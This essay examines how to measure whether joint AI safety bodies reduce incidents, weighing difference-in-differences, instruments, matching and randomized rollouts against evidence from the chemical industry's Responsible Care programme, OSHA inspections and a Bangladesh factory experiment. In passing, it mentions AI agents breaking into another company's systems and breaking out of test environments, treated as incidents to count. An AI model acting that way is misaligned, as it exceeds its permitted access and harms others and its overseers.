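One remedy is to move the baseline to before the announcement. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) notes that researchers who study staggered policies often assume "limited" anticipation, which allows an effect to begin early, provided they know how early. But an earlier baseline requires trends to stay parallel for longer, and for the Standards Authority it would also fall in the summer of the Hugging Face break-in and the August pauses.

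Those pauses show how hard it can be to classify an early change. If OpenAI paused training because it expected outside scrutiny from a future body, the pause was an early effect of that body and belongs in the estimate. If it paused because its agents had just broken into another company, the pause was part of a background trend that outsiders didn't share. The incident figures would be the same either way, so the evaluator would need the company's internal records to tell why it paused.

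Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, derives bounds for studies in which the no-anticipation and parallel-trends assumptions may both fail. When a policy has a clear announcement date, the time between announcement and start helps the researcher judge how much anticipation is plausible. Assuming some anticipation can even narrow the range of possible effects, presumably because a divergence just before the start then counts partly as an early effect, which leaves less unexplained drift to project forward. The anticipation period is harder to define for a plan that leaks to the press in stages, as the Standards Authority's did, than for a law with a published date.

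### Outsiders that follow a step behind

The most serious doubt about parallel trends for AI is that members may go through each wave of incidents before outsiders do. Members of these bodies include the companies that release the most capable models, and many outsiders release comparable ones later. Each new generation of agents can do more damage when it goes wrong, until engineers learn to contain it.

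In the following invented figures, incidents rise and fall in the same pattern in both groups, but half a year later among outsiders. The body starts after the third half-year and has no effect.

| Half-year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' incidents per million agent-hours | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Outsiders' incidents per million agent-hours | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

The members' rate falls by 10 and the outsiders' rate rises by 10, so the estimated effect is −20. An evaluator would credit the body with preventing two fifths of the members' incidents.

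None of the usual checks catches the error. Both rates rose by 10 each half-year before the start, so the event-study plot is flat over that period. Rambachan and Roth's bounds don't help either, because they are multiples of the worst earlier divergence, which was zero. Their method assumes that past divergences are a guide to future ones, and here the past contained no turning point. Ratios would give some warning, since the outsiders' rate doubled between the first two half-years while the members' rose by only 50%.

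An evaluator can deal with the lag by comparing companies at the same stage of a wave, lining up members and outsiders by the number of months since each released a model of a given capability, as measured on a common set of tests. The outsiders' fourth half-year would then match the members' third. This is better than comparing calendar months, but later companies can copy fixes that others have already found, so their wave may be milder for reasons unrelated to the body. And if members delay a release because of what they learn through the body, adjusting for release dates removes part of the body's effect along with the bias.

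Members' products may also change faster than outsiders' within a single generation. In the earlier example, ordinary agent-hours cause 2 incidents per million and risky ones cause 22. If members and outsiders both spend a tenth of their hours on risky work, both have 4 incidents per million. If members then double their risky share to a fifth and outsiders don't, the members' rate rises to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 22 = 6. An evaluator comparing the two groups would attribute this 50% increase to the body, though no system had become less safe. Calculating separate rates for customers' use, testing and training would again avoid the error, but outsiders would have to provide a breakdown of their agent-hours, and they have less reason than members to cooperate with the evaluation.

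Membership is also not random. If companies join because they expect trouble or have already decided to spend more on safety, their incident rates would have changed differently from outsiders' rates even if both groups had identical products and release dates.

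## Do companies that join differ from those that stay out?

Developers may join a joint safety body for reasons connected with their own safety, and this selection can make the body look better or worse than it is. Safer companies may join to signal quality, since customers can't inspect how a developer contains its agents but can easily check a list of members. Riskier companies may join for cover, so that after an accident they can say they followed accepted practice.

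Either motive can break the parallel trends assumption. Suppose the incident rate falls by 10% at companies that stay out. If the companies that join had already hired more safety staff, their rate might have fallen by 30% without the body. A body that has no effect would then seem to have cut incidents by about 22%, because 0.70 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.78.

Now suppose the companies that join are about to release riskier products, which would have raised their incident rate by 20% without the body. If the body prevents a fifth of their incidents, their rate ends at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times its old level. The body then seems to have raised incidents by 7%, because 0.96 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.07.

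Nobody seems to have measured which kinds of AI developer join a joint safety body. But the American chemical industry has run a comparable programme for nearly four decades, and researchers have matched its membership against government records of pollution and accidents at thousands of plants.

### Who joined Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a programme that every member has to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) described how the programme worked in its first ten years. Its six codes listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required firms to keep reducing waste but let each firm decide by how much. Firms graded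 their own progress every year. A member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a firm for failing to comply.

Firms had a reason to join that had little to do with their own plants. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so every firm suffered when one had an accident. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this harm to other firms grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Members could have gained this benefit without having fewer accidents.

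King and Lenox compared the firms that belonged in 1990 with those that didn't. Members were larger, more focused on chemicals and better known. To measure how well known a company was, the researchers asked MBA students in New York whether they recognised its name or brands. Members also released more toxic chemicals than other firms of similar size in the same line of business, and they tended to be in dirtier lines of business. This looks more like firms joining to shield themselves from criticism than to show that they performed well. But the researchers warned that members might have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

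### Members' pollution before and after

To see whether members then improved, King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants report their own emissions, and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is. They scored each plant relative to plants of its size in the same sub-industry and year.

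After 1990, members' scores improved more slowly than outsiders' scores. The firm-level difference was 0.045 a year, compared with a typical yearly change of about 0.4. This comparison assumes that members and outsiders with the same size, fame, sector and past emissions would have improved equally without the programme.

The researchers then relaxed that assumption by giving each firm its own constant, which accounts for any lasting differences between firms. The estimate became −0.070, with a margin of error from about −0.15 to +0.01, so it no longer clearly differed from zero. This method estimates the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those, with membership growing from 130 firms to 160.

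King and Lenox also compared emissions before and after the programme. After 1989, the yearly reduction sped up by about 11 percentage points among outsiders and only about 2 among members, and they concluded that members were improving no faster than before. The results were more favourable to members when they compared each plant with its own past, with the yearly reduction speeding up by about 11 points at members' plants and 19 at outsiders'. In both comparisons, members' reductions sped up less than outsiders', while the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. If the association had looked only at its members' totals, it could have claimed that the programme was a great success.

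### A push that has nothing to do with safety

A constant for each firm doesn't help if firms join because their risks are about to change. An evaluator then needs something that pushed some firms to join but didn't otherwise affect their accidents. Economists call this an instrumental variable, or instrument.

Suppose a tax rule happens to make membership cheaper for half the firms in an industry. Of the firms that get this push, 60% join, against 20% of the rest. The pushed firms have 2.0 accidents a year per 100 plants, and the rest have 2.4. If the tax rule affects accidents only through membership, then

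effect of membership = difference in accident rates ÷ difference in share that joined = (2.0 − 2.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2) = −1.

Membership therefore prevents one accident a year per 100 plants, at least among firms that joined because of the tax rule. Dangerous firms may be keener to join, but because this comparison is not between members and outsiders, that does not bias the estimate as long as the tax rule favoured dangerous and safe firms equally.

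Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied this idea to 2,963 chemical plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three or more in hospital, which employers must report to the federal workplace safety agency. Their slides for the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, list 304 such accidents. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants and other firms' plants had 1.12, so a simple comparison would suggest that Responsible Care made plants 42% more dangerous.

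The instrument for membership in Responsible Care came from air-pollution law, which requires plants that emit certain hazardous air pollutants to install the best available controls. A firm whose emissions consisted largely of these pollutants had to clean up whether or not it joined, so meeting the programme's pollution code cost it little extra, and joining brought good publicity. Firms with a higher share of these pollutants in their emissions were more likely to be members.

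For the instrument to work, that share must not affect accidents in any other way. The researchers gave three reasons to believe this:

- The equipment is different. Plants burn off or absorb the pollutants before they reach the open air, whereas they prevent accidents with machine guards and by controlling pressure and heat.
- One federal agency regulates emissions and another regulates workers' safety, and the two coordinate poorly.
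- Even if a plant cut its use of chemicals that cause cancer, the benefit to workers' health would take years to appear and wouldn't show up as fewer accidents.

They fitted two equations together, one for joining and one for accidents, instead of using the simple division above. The equations allow unmeasured traits to influence both, and assume that these traits follow a normal distribution. They found that member plants had 1.32 accidents a year per 100 plants and would have had 4.31 without the programme, a reduction of 2.99, or 69.3%.

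The size of this effect deserves little trust. It was statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it implies that without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents per plant as outsiders actually had. The researchers also estimated a larger reduction, of 5.75 per 100 plants, for the subset of accidents that involved fires, leaks, explosions or breaches of rules related to the codes. In the model for this subset, members' rate without the programme is 6.70, which is impossible if the rate for all accidents is 4.31. The two estimates can conflict because the researchers fitted the models separately.

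### Matching members with similar outsiders

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried matching, which doesn't need an instrument. The evaluator uses measured traits, such as a plant's size and past inspections, to estimate how likely each plant was to belong to a member firm, then compares each member plant with non-member plants that had about the same likelihood. The difference in their accidents is the estimated effect of membership. This assumes that, among plants with the same measured traits, nothing unmeasured affects both membership and accidents.

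Matching gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. Members actually had 1.59, which suggests that they would have had about 2.25 without the programme and that it prevented about 29% of accidents instead of 69%. At the study's figure of $26 million of property damage per accident, the estimated savings across the 1,037 member plants are about $180 million a year using matching and about $800 million using the instrument.

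If members faced dangers that the measured traits missed, matching would understate the programme's benefit and the larger figure could be nearer the truth, but there is no reason to prefer it if the instrument was faulty. Both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents, while the simple comparison suggests the opposite. I think a reduction is plausible, but I would treat its size as unknown.

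### How the instrument can fail

An instrument fails if whatever pushes firms to join also affects accidents directly. Engineers who refit a plant to meet air-pollution rules may also replace old valves, which would make the programme look better than it was. But some hazardous air pollutants are also flammable or acutely poisonous, so firms that emit a lot of them may have more accidents anyway, which would make the programme look worse.

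In the invented example, suppose the tax rule prevented 0.2 accidents per 100 plants other than through membership. Only half of the gap of 0.4 would then be due to membership, and the true effect would be −0.5 instead of −1. The error is larger when the rule has less effect on joining. If the rule had raised the share that joined only from 20% to 25%, the same direct effect of 0.2 would shift the estimate by 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4 accidents per 100 plants.

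The relationship between a firm's pollutants and its likelihood of joining can also change over time. In an appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) fitted a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010. Firms with a higher share of hazardous air pollutants were less likely to be members between 1995 and 2004, but from 2005 the share made no clear difference. The estimated effect of membership also changed, from more accidents in the first period to fewer in the second, though neither result was significant at the 5% level.

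This wasn't an exact repeat, because the years, plants and control variables differed. But it shows how easily one can argue that the instrument makes firms either more or less likely to join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran expected firms under pressure from air rules to join because they had already paid for most of what the programme asked. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a 2014 version of their study, Li, Khanna and Vidovic expected such firms to stay out to avoid further costs.

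### The same programme and more pollution

The two researchers who studied accidents also re-examined pollution. They thought King and Lenox's data were too noisy, partly because some plant sizes relied on a production figure that plants reported inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They used two sets of instruments to predict whether a firm joined Responsible Care. The first set described the firm's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey could lead Dow Chemical to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too, even though nothing in Louisiana had changed. This approach assumes that cleaner methods don't spread between a firm's plants. The second set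 included whether the firm belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in its part of the industry.

"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

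Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, shows how much selection matters. It measured pollution per employee at 2,735 plants. Members appeared to pollute about 24% more than outsiders without instruments and about 5% more with them, with a margin of error from −2% to 12%. The paper's explanation was that firms that found it hard to cut pollution had joined to look green. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution, but this one found no clear effect on average and the published one found a harmful effect, so the choice of plants and measure evidently matters too.

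The researchers tested their instruments for consistency with one another and found no conflict. Such a test can detect one bad instrument among good ones but can miss a flaw they all share. For instance, firms that belonged to the trade association before 1989 may have run older plants with different prospects for improvement.

### Outside certification from 2005

Critics had long doubted that members kept their promises. In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to Li and colleagues, 58% responded, and only 17% of those (about 19 plants) answered all nine. From 2005 the association required every member to get a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years.

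*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compares members of Responsible Care with outsiders before and after the programme added outside auditors. It covers 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms from 1996 to 2010 and finds no significant effect on accidents. The estimate assumes that accidents at the two groups' plants would have followed parallel trends without certification. The result held after several corrections for selection. The study estimates the effect of adding the auditors and does not measure whether the programme already prevented accidents.

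"No significant effect" here doesn't rule out a large effect in either direction. In the 2014 version, which had 1,460 facilities and 150 accidents, Li and colleagues estimated that certification added 0.09 accidents a year per 100 plants, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.44 to a rise of 0.62. Members averaged 0.81 on the same measure, so certification could have halved their accidents or raised them by three quarters. Certification seemed to have a significant benefit in 2009 because no member plant had an accident that year, but none had one in 2004 either, before certification began.

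The trade association refused the researchers' repeated requests for its past membership lists. They had to assume that firms on the lists for both 2001 and 2005 had been members throughout, and they excluded data after 2001 for firms that had left by 2005.

### Why accidents and pollution might respond differently

The accident and pollution studies cover the same programme over the same years, and two researchers worked on both. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by what each improvement cost a firm and what the firm gained. Fewer accidents mean fewer lawsuits and lower insurance premiums, and managers can prevent some accidents cheaply by being more attentive. Responsible Care encouraged this, because plants had to audit themselves and chief executives faced questions from their peers at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often required expensive new equipment, and the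 law didn't limit some of the chemicals on the register, so a firm gained little by releasing less of them.

The later work on certification fits this account. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that members' emissions fell relative to outsiders' after certification began, as Li and colleagues report. Auditors may make more difference where a firm has little self-interested reason to act. Still, the contrast may be partly due to method, because the two studies used different instruments and serious accidents are so rare that chance strongly affects the estimates.

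An AI body could face the same split. A developer whose agents damage its own servers pays for the repairs, so it has reason to use what other members tell it. It has less reason to spend money on preventing harms that fall mostly on strangers, such as scams that criminals run with its model. An evaluator who combined both kinds of incident in one rate could miss a benefit to developers and a failure to protect strangers.

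### What the trade association publishes

The trade association advertises its members' progress without any of this machinery. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Safety and Security By The Numbers* gives these changes since 2017:

| Measure among members | Change since 2017 |
|---|---|
| Recordable injury and illness rate, employees | −24% |
| Recordable injury and illness rate, contractors | −6% |
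| Distribution incidents | −35% |
| Tier 1 process safety events (the association's category for serious leaks, fires and explosions) | −22% |

These may be real improvements, but the council doesn't say how outsiders did over the same years. If their employees' injury rate also fell by 24%, the members' drop would be no evidence that membership helped. The figures also can't serve as a before-and-after comparison, since the programme was already nearly thirty years old in 2017. The list of members may have changed as well. If a firm with many accidents left the association, the members' total would fall even if no plant had become safer.

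The programme's opponents made the same mistake of looking only at members. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Irresponsible Care* counted at least 25,188 accidents between 1990 and 2003 at companies that then belonged to the association, and reported that the number had not declined. This count can't show whether accidents would have risen without the programme. It also includes everything reported to a national hotline, from an oil sheen on water to a fatal explosion.

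### What might push an AI developer to join?

The nearest equivalent to the air-pollution rules is the computing-power threshold in California's and New York's AI laws. A company that already has to report incidents gives up little by joining a body that asks for the same, so companies just above the threshold may be more likely to join than those just below it. But the threshold fails as an instrument because the laws can affect the number of recorded incidents even if no company joins. They are meant to reduce incidents, and they also change how many get reported. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran gave three arguments that the air-pollution rules did not have this problem.

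Earlier membership of the Frontier Model Forum could help predict which developers join the Standards Authority, as membership of the chemical association before 1989 predicted which companies took part in Responsible Care. But developers presumably joined the Forum partly because they cared about safety or worried about their own risks. The Forum also shares threat information, which may prevent incidents even without the Authority.

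A developer's home country is another candidate. An American company was probably under more pressure to sign Trump's Accord than a French one, and the reverse may be true of Macron's Paris Call. However, a company's country also affects which laws it must follow, who its customers are and how closely journalists watch it. Big customers could also push companies to join, for example if banks began to buy only from members. But banks also demand tighter security from their suppliers, and the AI agents they use do different work from a chatbot for teenagers.

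An evaluator would want to match each member with an outsider that has similar model capabilities, agent-hours, share of risky testing, safety staff and past incidents. Public tests give a fair idea of capabilities. Most of the rest is private, and a company that stays out has little reason to reveal it. Matching on past incidents brings back regression to the mean, because a usually safe company in a bad year would match a company that is always dangerous. Some members may have no match. Few outsiders will resemble Google, and those that come closest, such as Meta, have signed the Accord and so already promise some of the same controls.

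The best instrument would be a lottery run by the Standards Authority. If more companies applied than it could assess in its first year, it could draw lots to decide which entered first. A lottery can favour safe or dangerous applicants only by chance. With six applicants, though, the three most dangerous would end up in the same half in one draw out of ten.

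## What if outsiders are affected too, or every large developer joins?

Even if the Standards Authority chose its first members by lottery, it could change incident rates at the companies that had to wait. Those companies might copy the practices it published, or attract criminals whom members had shut out. Economists call these effects spillovers, and they distort any comparison between members and outsiders.

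### What spillovers do to the estimate

Suppose a body cuts its members' incident rate by 30%, and nobody's rate would have changed without it. If the body doesn't affect outsiders, dividing the members' after-to-before ratio by the outsiders' correctly gives 0.70 ÷ 1.00 = 0.70.

Now suppose members publish their practices, and outsiders copy enough of them to cut their own rate by 10%. The evaluator gets

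0.70 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.78,

an apparent reduction of 22%. If people who misuse AI instead move from members to outsiders and raise the outsiders' rate by 10%, the evaluator gets

0.70 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.64,

an apparent reduction of 36%. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) derives the equivalent rule for the subtraction formula, in which the estimate is the effect on members minus the effect on outsiders.

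These errors can make the less useful body look like the better one. Suppose members have 100 incidents a year before the body starts and outsiders have 50, with constant exposure:

| | Practices spread to outsiders | Misuse moves to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Members' incidents | 100 → 70 | 100 → 70 |
| Outsiders' incidents | 50 → 45 | 50 → 55 |
| Incidents prevented across all companies | 35 | 25 |
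| Incidents prevented according to the comparison | 20 | 40 |

In the extreme case, all 30 incidents that members avoid happen at outsiders instead. Members' incidents fall from 100 to 70 and outsiders' rise from 50 to 80, so the estimated ratio is 0.70 ÷ 1.60 ≈ 0.44. This is a 56% reduction, even though the total number of incidents is unchanged. If outsiders copy all of the members' safety practices and also improve by 30%, the estimated reduction is zero.

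Limits on the spillover are hard to justify, but an evaluator who has them can correct for it by multiplying the estimated ratio by the factor by which the body changed outsiders' incident rate. If the comparison gives 0.75 and the body changed the outsiders' rate by at most 10% either way, the true ratio lies between 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68 and 0.75 × 1.1 ≈ 0.83. The body then cut members' incidents by between 17% and 33%.

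### How far safety practices spread

In *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) measured how workplace inspections in the United States affected sites that were not inspected. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had chosen some of the inspected sites at random. One extra inspection lowered the rate of injuries that kept people off work by 2.2% at the same firm's other sites over the next four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same region. They found no clear effect on neighbouring sites owned by other firms.

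Publicity had a much wider effect. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about sites that broke safety rules. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that other sites then complied better and had fewer injuries, and that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

By analogy, a body whose members exchange warnings in confidence should distort the comparison between members and outsiders less than one that publishes standards or names offenders. But AI companies already publish a lot. Anthropic described malicious operations it had disrupted in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), partly in the hope that other developers would recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. If outsiders learn from such reports, they have fewer incidents and the difference between the two groups shrinks.

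### Do malicious users move to another model?

Developers have reported that some malicious users use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company was increasingly disrupting groups that appeared to do so. In one case, an influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again notes that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work.

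This shows that malicious users can switch models, but not that a ban makes them do so. Someone who uses two models for the same task can carry on with the second if one company bans them, but someone who uses each for a different task may have to stop. The most direct claim that bans lead to switching comes from Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of Resemble.ai, who told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's report showed bad actors "hopping between models when they get banned". His company sells deepfake detection tools, and he was arguing for more detection.

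Nobody seems to have measured how much misuse moves to other companies after a ban. To measure it, members could tighten a safeguard on different dates and see whether the same kind of misuse rises at other companies in the following weeks. Outsiders would have to share their figures.

Only deliberate misuse can move in this way. If a company stops its own agents from breaking out of a test environment, that doesn't cause breakouts at other companies. Evaluators should therefore estimate effects on misuse and on accidents separately, since a comparison with outsiders may overstate the effect on misuse and understate the effect on accidents.

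### When there are no outsiders left

If every large developer eventually joins, the evaluator can compare members with companies that haven't joined yet, but only until the last one joins. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) gives an example with three regions that adopt a policy one after another. All three have adopted it by the fourth period, so the method can't estimate any effect for that period.

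The White House Accord is close to a case where every large developer joins, because most of the leading American developers signed it on the same day. The remaining outsiders are mostly smaller or foreign, so an evaluator has to build a better comparison from them or find one inside the member companies.

### Building a comparison from smaller developers

Synthetic control replaces the ordinary average of outsiders with a weighted one. The evaluator chooses weights so that the mix reproduces the member's incident rate before the body started, then uses the same weights to estimate what the member's rate would have been afterwards. Here is an invented example, in incidents per million agent-hours:

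| Half-year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (after the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 30 | 27 | 24 | 18 |
| Outsider P | 40 | 34 | 30 | 26 |
| Outsider Q | 20 | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Half P, half Q | 30 | 27 | 24 | 21 |

The average of the two outsiders' rates matches the member's rate exactly for three half-years, although neither outsider's rate is close to it alone. The estimated effect is 18 − 21 = −3. This assumes that the average would have kept matching the member's rate if the body had never existed.

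For a leading AI developer, there may be no such mix. The weights are normally positive and add up to one, so a mix can't have a higher rate than the outsider with the highest rate. If the most capable agents cause 45 incidents per million agent-hours and no outsider's rate is above 40, no set of weights will reach 45.

Even a close match between developers' incident rates can be a coincidence. A small developer might have 24 incidents per million because it runs simple agents with few safeguards, while a large one has the same rate because it runs powerful agents with many safeguards. When the large developer releases a new generation of agents, its rate may jump for reasons that don't affect the small one. A long record of close matches would make coincidence less likely, and *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) assumes many periods before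 the intervention. Developers have few comparable periods because their agents change so quickly.

According to the same paper, spillovers can distort the estimate more here than in an ordinary difference-in-differences. If misuse moves from the member to outsider P and raises P's last figure from 26 to 32, the mix rises from 21 to 24 and the estimated effect doubles from −3 to −6. In an equal average of ten outsiders, P's weight would be only a tenth. The method may even give more weight to the affected companies, since the outsider whose models are most like the member's is the best match and probably also the first place a banned user would try.

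Dropping P would leave only Q, which is a poor match. The paper instead keeps every outsider and estimates the spillover along with the effect, but the evaluator has to know something beforehand about which outsiders the spillover reaches.

### Comparing kinds of incident

An evaluator can also use the members' records alone, comparing incidents the body tries to prevent with incidents outside its remit. For a body that works on hacking and weapons, the comparison might be false and damaging claims that chatbots make about real people. If hacking incidents per unit of exposure fall to 60% of their earlier level and false claims fall to 80%, the estimated effect is 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75, a 25% reduction. Dividing the two cancels out anything that changes both rates by the same proportion, such as a general improvement in the models.

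This requires that both kinds of incident would have changed by the same proportion without the body, which is doubtful even for closely related kinds of misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026), the use of AI for phishing fell by 8.6% during the study, while its use to find accounts inside networks that hackers had already entered rose by 8.9%. If these were incident rates, a body that had no effect and covered only phishing would seem to have cut it by 16% (0.914 ÷ 1.089 ≈ 0.84). If the body covered only the search for accounts, it would seem to have increased it by 19%.

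The body can also affect incidents outside its remit. A filter that members build to block weapons questions may block other dangerous requests too, which would hide some of the benefit. Or managers may move safety staff from other problems to the ones the body checks, which would increase incidents outside the remit and make the body look more effective than it is.

If a few outsiders remain, a triple difference can remove industry-wide trends that affect one kind of incident more than another. Suppose outsiders' hacking incidents fall by 10% and their false claims don't change. Hacking then fell to 0.90 of its old level relative to false claims even without the body, so the members' result of 0.75 becomes 0.75 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.83, a reduction of 17%.

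*Three's a crowd* (2026) shows that spillovers also bias this estimate. The paper's correction works even if hackers switch from attacking members to attacking outsiders, as long as the body leaves some outsiders unaffected. The correction fails if the body also changes the number of incidents outside its remit.

### Comparing companies by how fully they adopt a practice

Members of the same body may adopt its practices to different degrees. Suppose company A goes from isolating none of its test agents from the internet to isolating 90% of them, while B goes from none to 30%. A's rate falls by 9 incidents per million agent-hours and B's by 3. Dividing the difference in results by the difference in adoption gives

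(9 − 3) ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = 10,

so isolating every agent would prevent 10 incidents per million.

According to *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015), this calculation requires parallel trends and an effect that stays the same over time for anyone who already used the practice. If both companies increase their use, as here, the effect must also be the same at both.

That last condition is likely to fail, because a sensible company isolates its most dangerous agents first. If B's 30% included nearly all of its risky work, B's rate might also fall by 9. The formula would then give (9 − 9) ÷ 0.6 = 0, even though the practice had prevented incidents at both companies.

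A valid result would still measure the practice and not the body, which deserves credit only if companies isolated more agents because of it.

### Introducing a practice in random order

A body can create a comparison in advance by choosing at random where to introduce a practice first. Suppose members have 40 test environments and want to add a new barrier between their agents and the internet. They pick 20 at random to get the barrier in January and add it to the other 20 in July. If the first 20 don't affect the others, any difference between the two groups' incident rates from January through June is due to either the barrier or chance.

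Random dates also simplify the analysis when there are more than two groups. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (2018) shows that, when dates are random, the standard estimate is a weighted average of the effects of adopting earlier instead of later. The evaluator no longer has to argue that the groups would have followed parallel trends.

### Random inspections in California

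From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces the agency hadn't chosen. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees, and each pair came from the same industry and region.

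After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms (margin of error about 2% to 16%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 40%). These ranges are converted from the abstract's figures, −0.177 to −0.021 and −0.513 to −0.083, which fit the estimates only as logarithms. There was no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs or were more likely to close.

They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than from the logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find those logs incomplete and order the firm to keep better ones, so an inspection can raise recorded injuries while preventing real ones. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee, in testimony with the same title, that the injury rates very large factories reported more than doubled in the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor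 records.

The US Department of Labor's review classes Levine's study as nonexperimental and its evidence as "moderate", although Levine presented it as a randomised trial. This is because the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they had to find comparison firms by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms on the list, and a skipped firm could have ended up in the comparison group. The review notes, however, that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections. If an AI body allocates audits by lottery, it should keep the full list of candidates and the result of the draw.

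The study could measure injuries, their costs and the effects on business, but not how the threat of inspection affected firms that no inspector visited. If AI developers knew that an auditor might pick any product, all their teams might take more care. Comparing audited products with unaudited ones would miss that benefit.

OSHA also used random selection across much of the country because it couldn't inspect every site on its list of dangerous workplaces. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) describes a planned study of about 29,000 establishments in that programme. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. They also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by sending inspectors where it expected them to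 prevent the most injuries.

An AI body with few accredited auditors would face the same choice. It could send some auditors to the most worrying systems and assign the rest by lottery, and it would learn from the lottery where audits help most.

### Safety committees in Bangladesh

The other experiment took place inside a joint body of competing companies. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. Twenty-nine buyers, including Walmart, Gap and Target, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety to improve conditions at the 600 to 700 factories that supplied them. One of its programmes made factories comply with a law on safety committees, in which workers and managers look for hazards together.

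The Alliance introduced all its programmes in stages because it couldn't reach every factory at once. Boudreau persuaded it to choose the order at random for her study, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024). Between January and December 2017, the Alliance sent her six batches of eligible factories, and she assigned half of each batch to start at once. These 41 factories got two days of training for committee members and six months of close monitoring. The other 43 joined after the study.

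Boudreau expected stronger committees to make workers more willing to report injuries. She therefore used three measures of safety, from the least to the most dependent on reporting:

- Her team's index of safety conditions and awareness improved by about 0.15 standard deviations, which she calls a small effect. It came mainly from a checklist that assessors filled in on the factory floor, covering things such as machine guards and protective equipment.
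- The share of workers who visited the factory clinic each day fell by 15% to 16%. She treats this as suggestive, because only 62 factories had usable records and the result fell just short of the usual 5% standard of significance.
- Injuries in the factories' official registers rose by 25%, though this could have been chance. The rise came from minor injuries, while major ones fell slightly.

An evaluator with only the official registers might have concluded that the committees made factories more dangerous.

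The Alliance was created in response to the deaths at Rana Plaza, but the experiment could not measure the effect on deaths because nobody died at any of the factories during the study. After nine or ten months, the early factories still scored higher on the safety index, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The Alliance's own records overstated what it had achieved. Of 36 factories that had started the programme by the second visit, 13 had committees that had not yet done the risk assessment the law required. The Alliance had recorded all 13 as having done it. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the document. An evaluator who compares AI companies by how fully they have adopted a practice should therefore check this independently.

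The programme also worked much better at factories that were already well managed, and safety did not improve at the badly managed ones. This is another reason to distrust comparisons of companies by how much they adopt, because well-run companies may both adopt more and benefit more from what they adopt.

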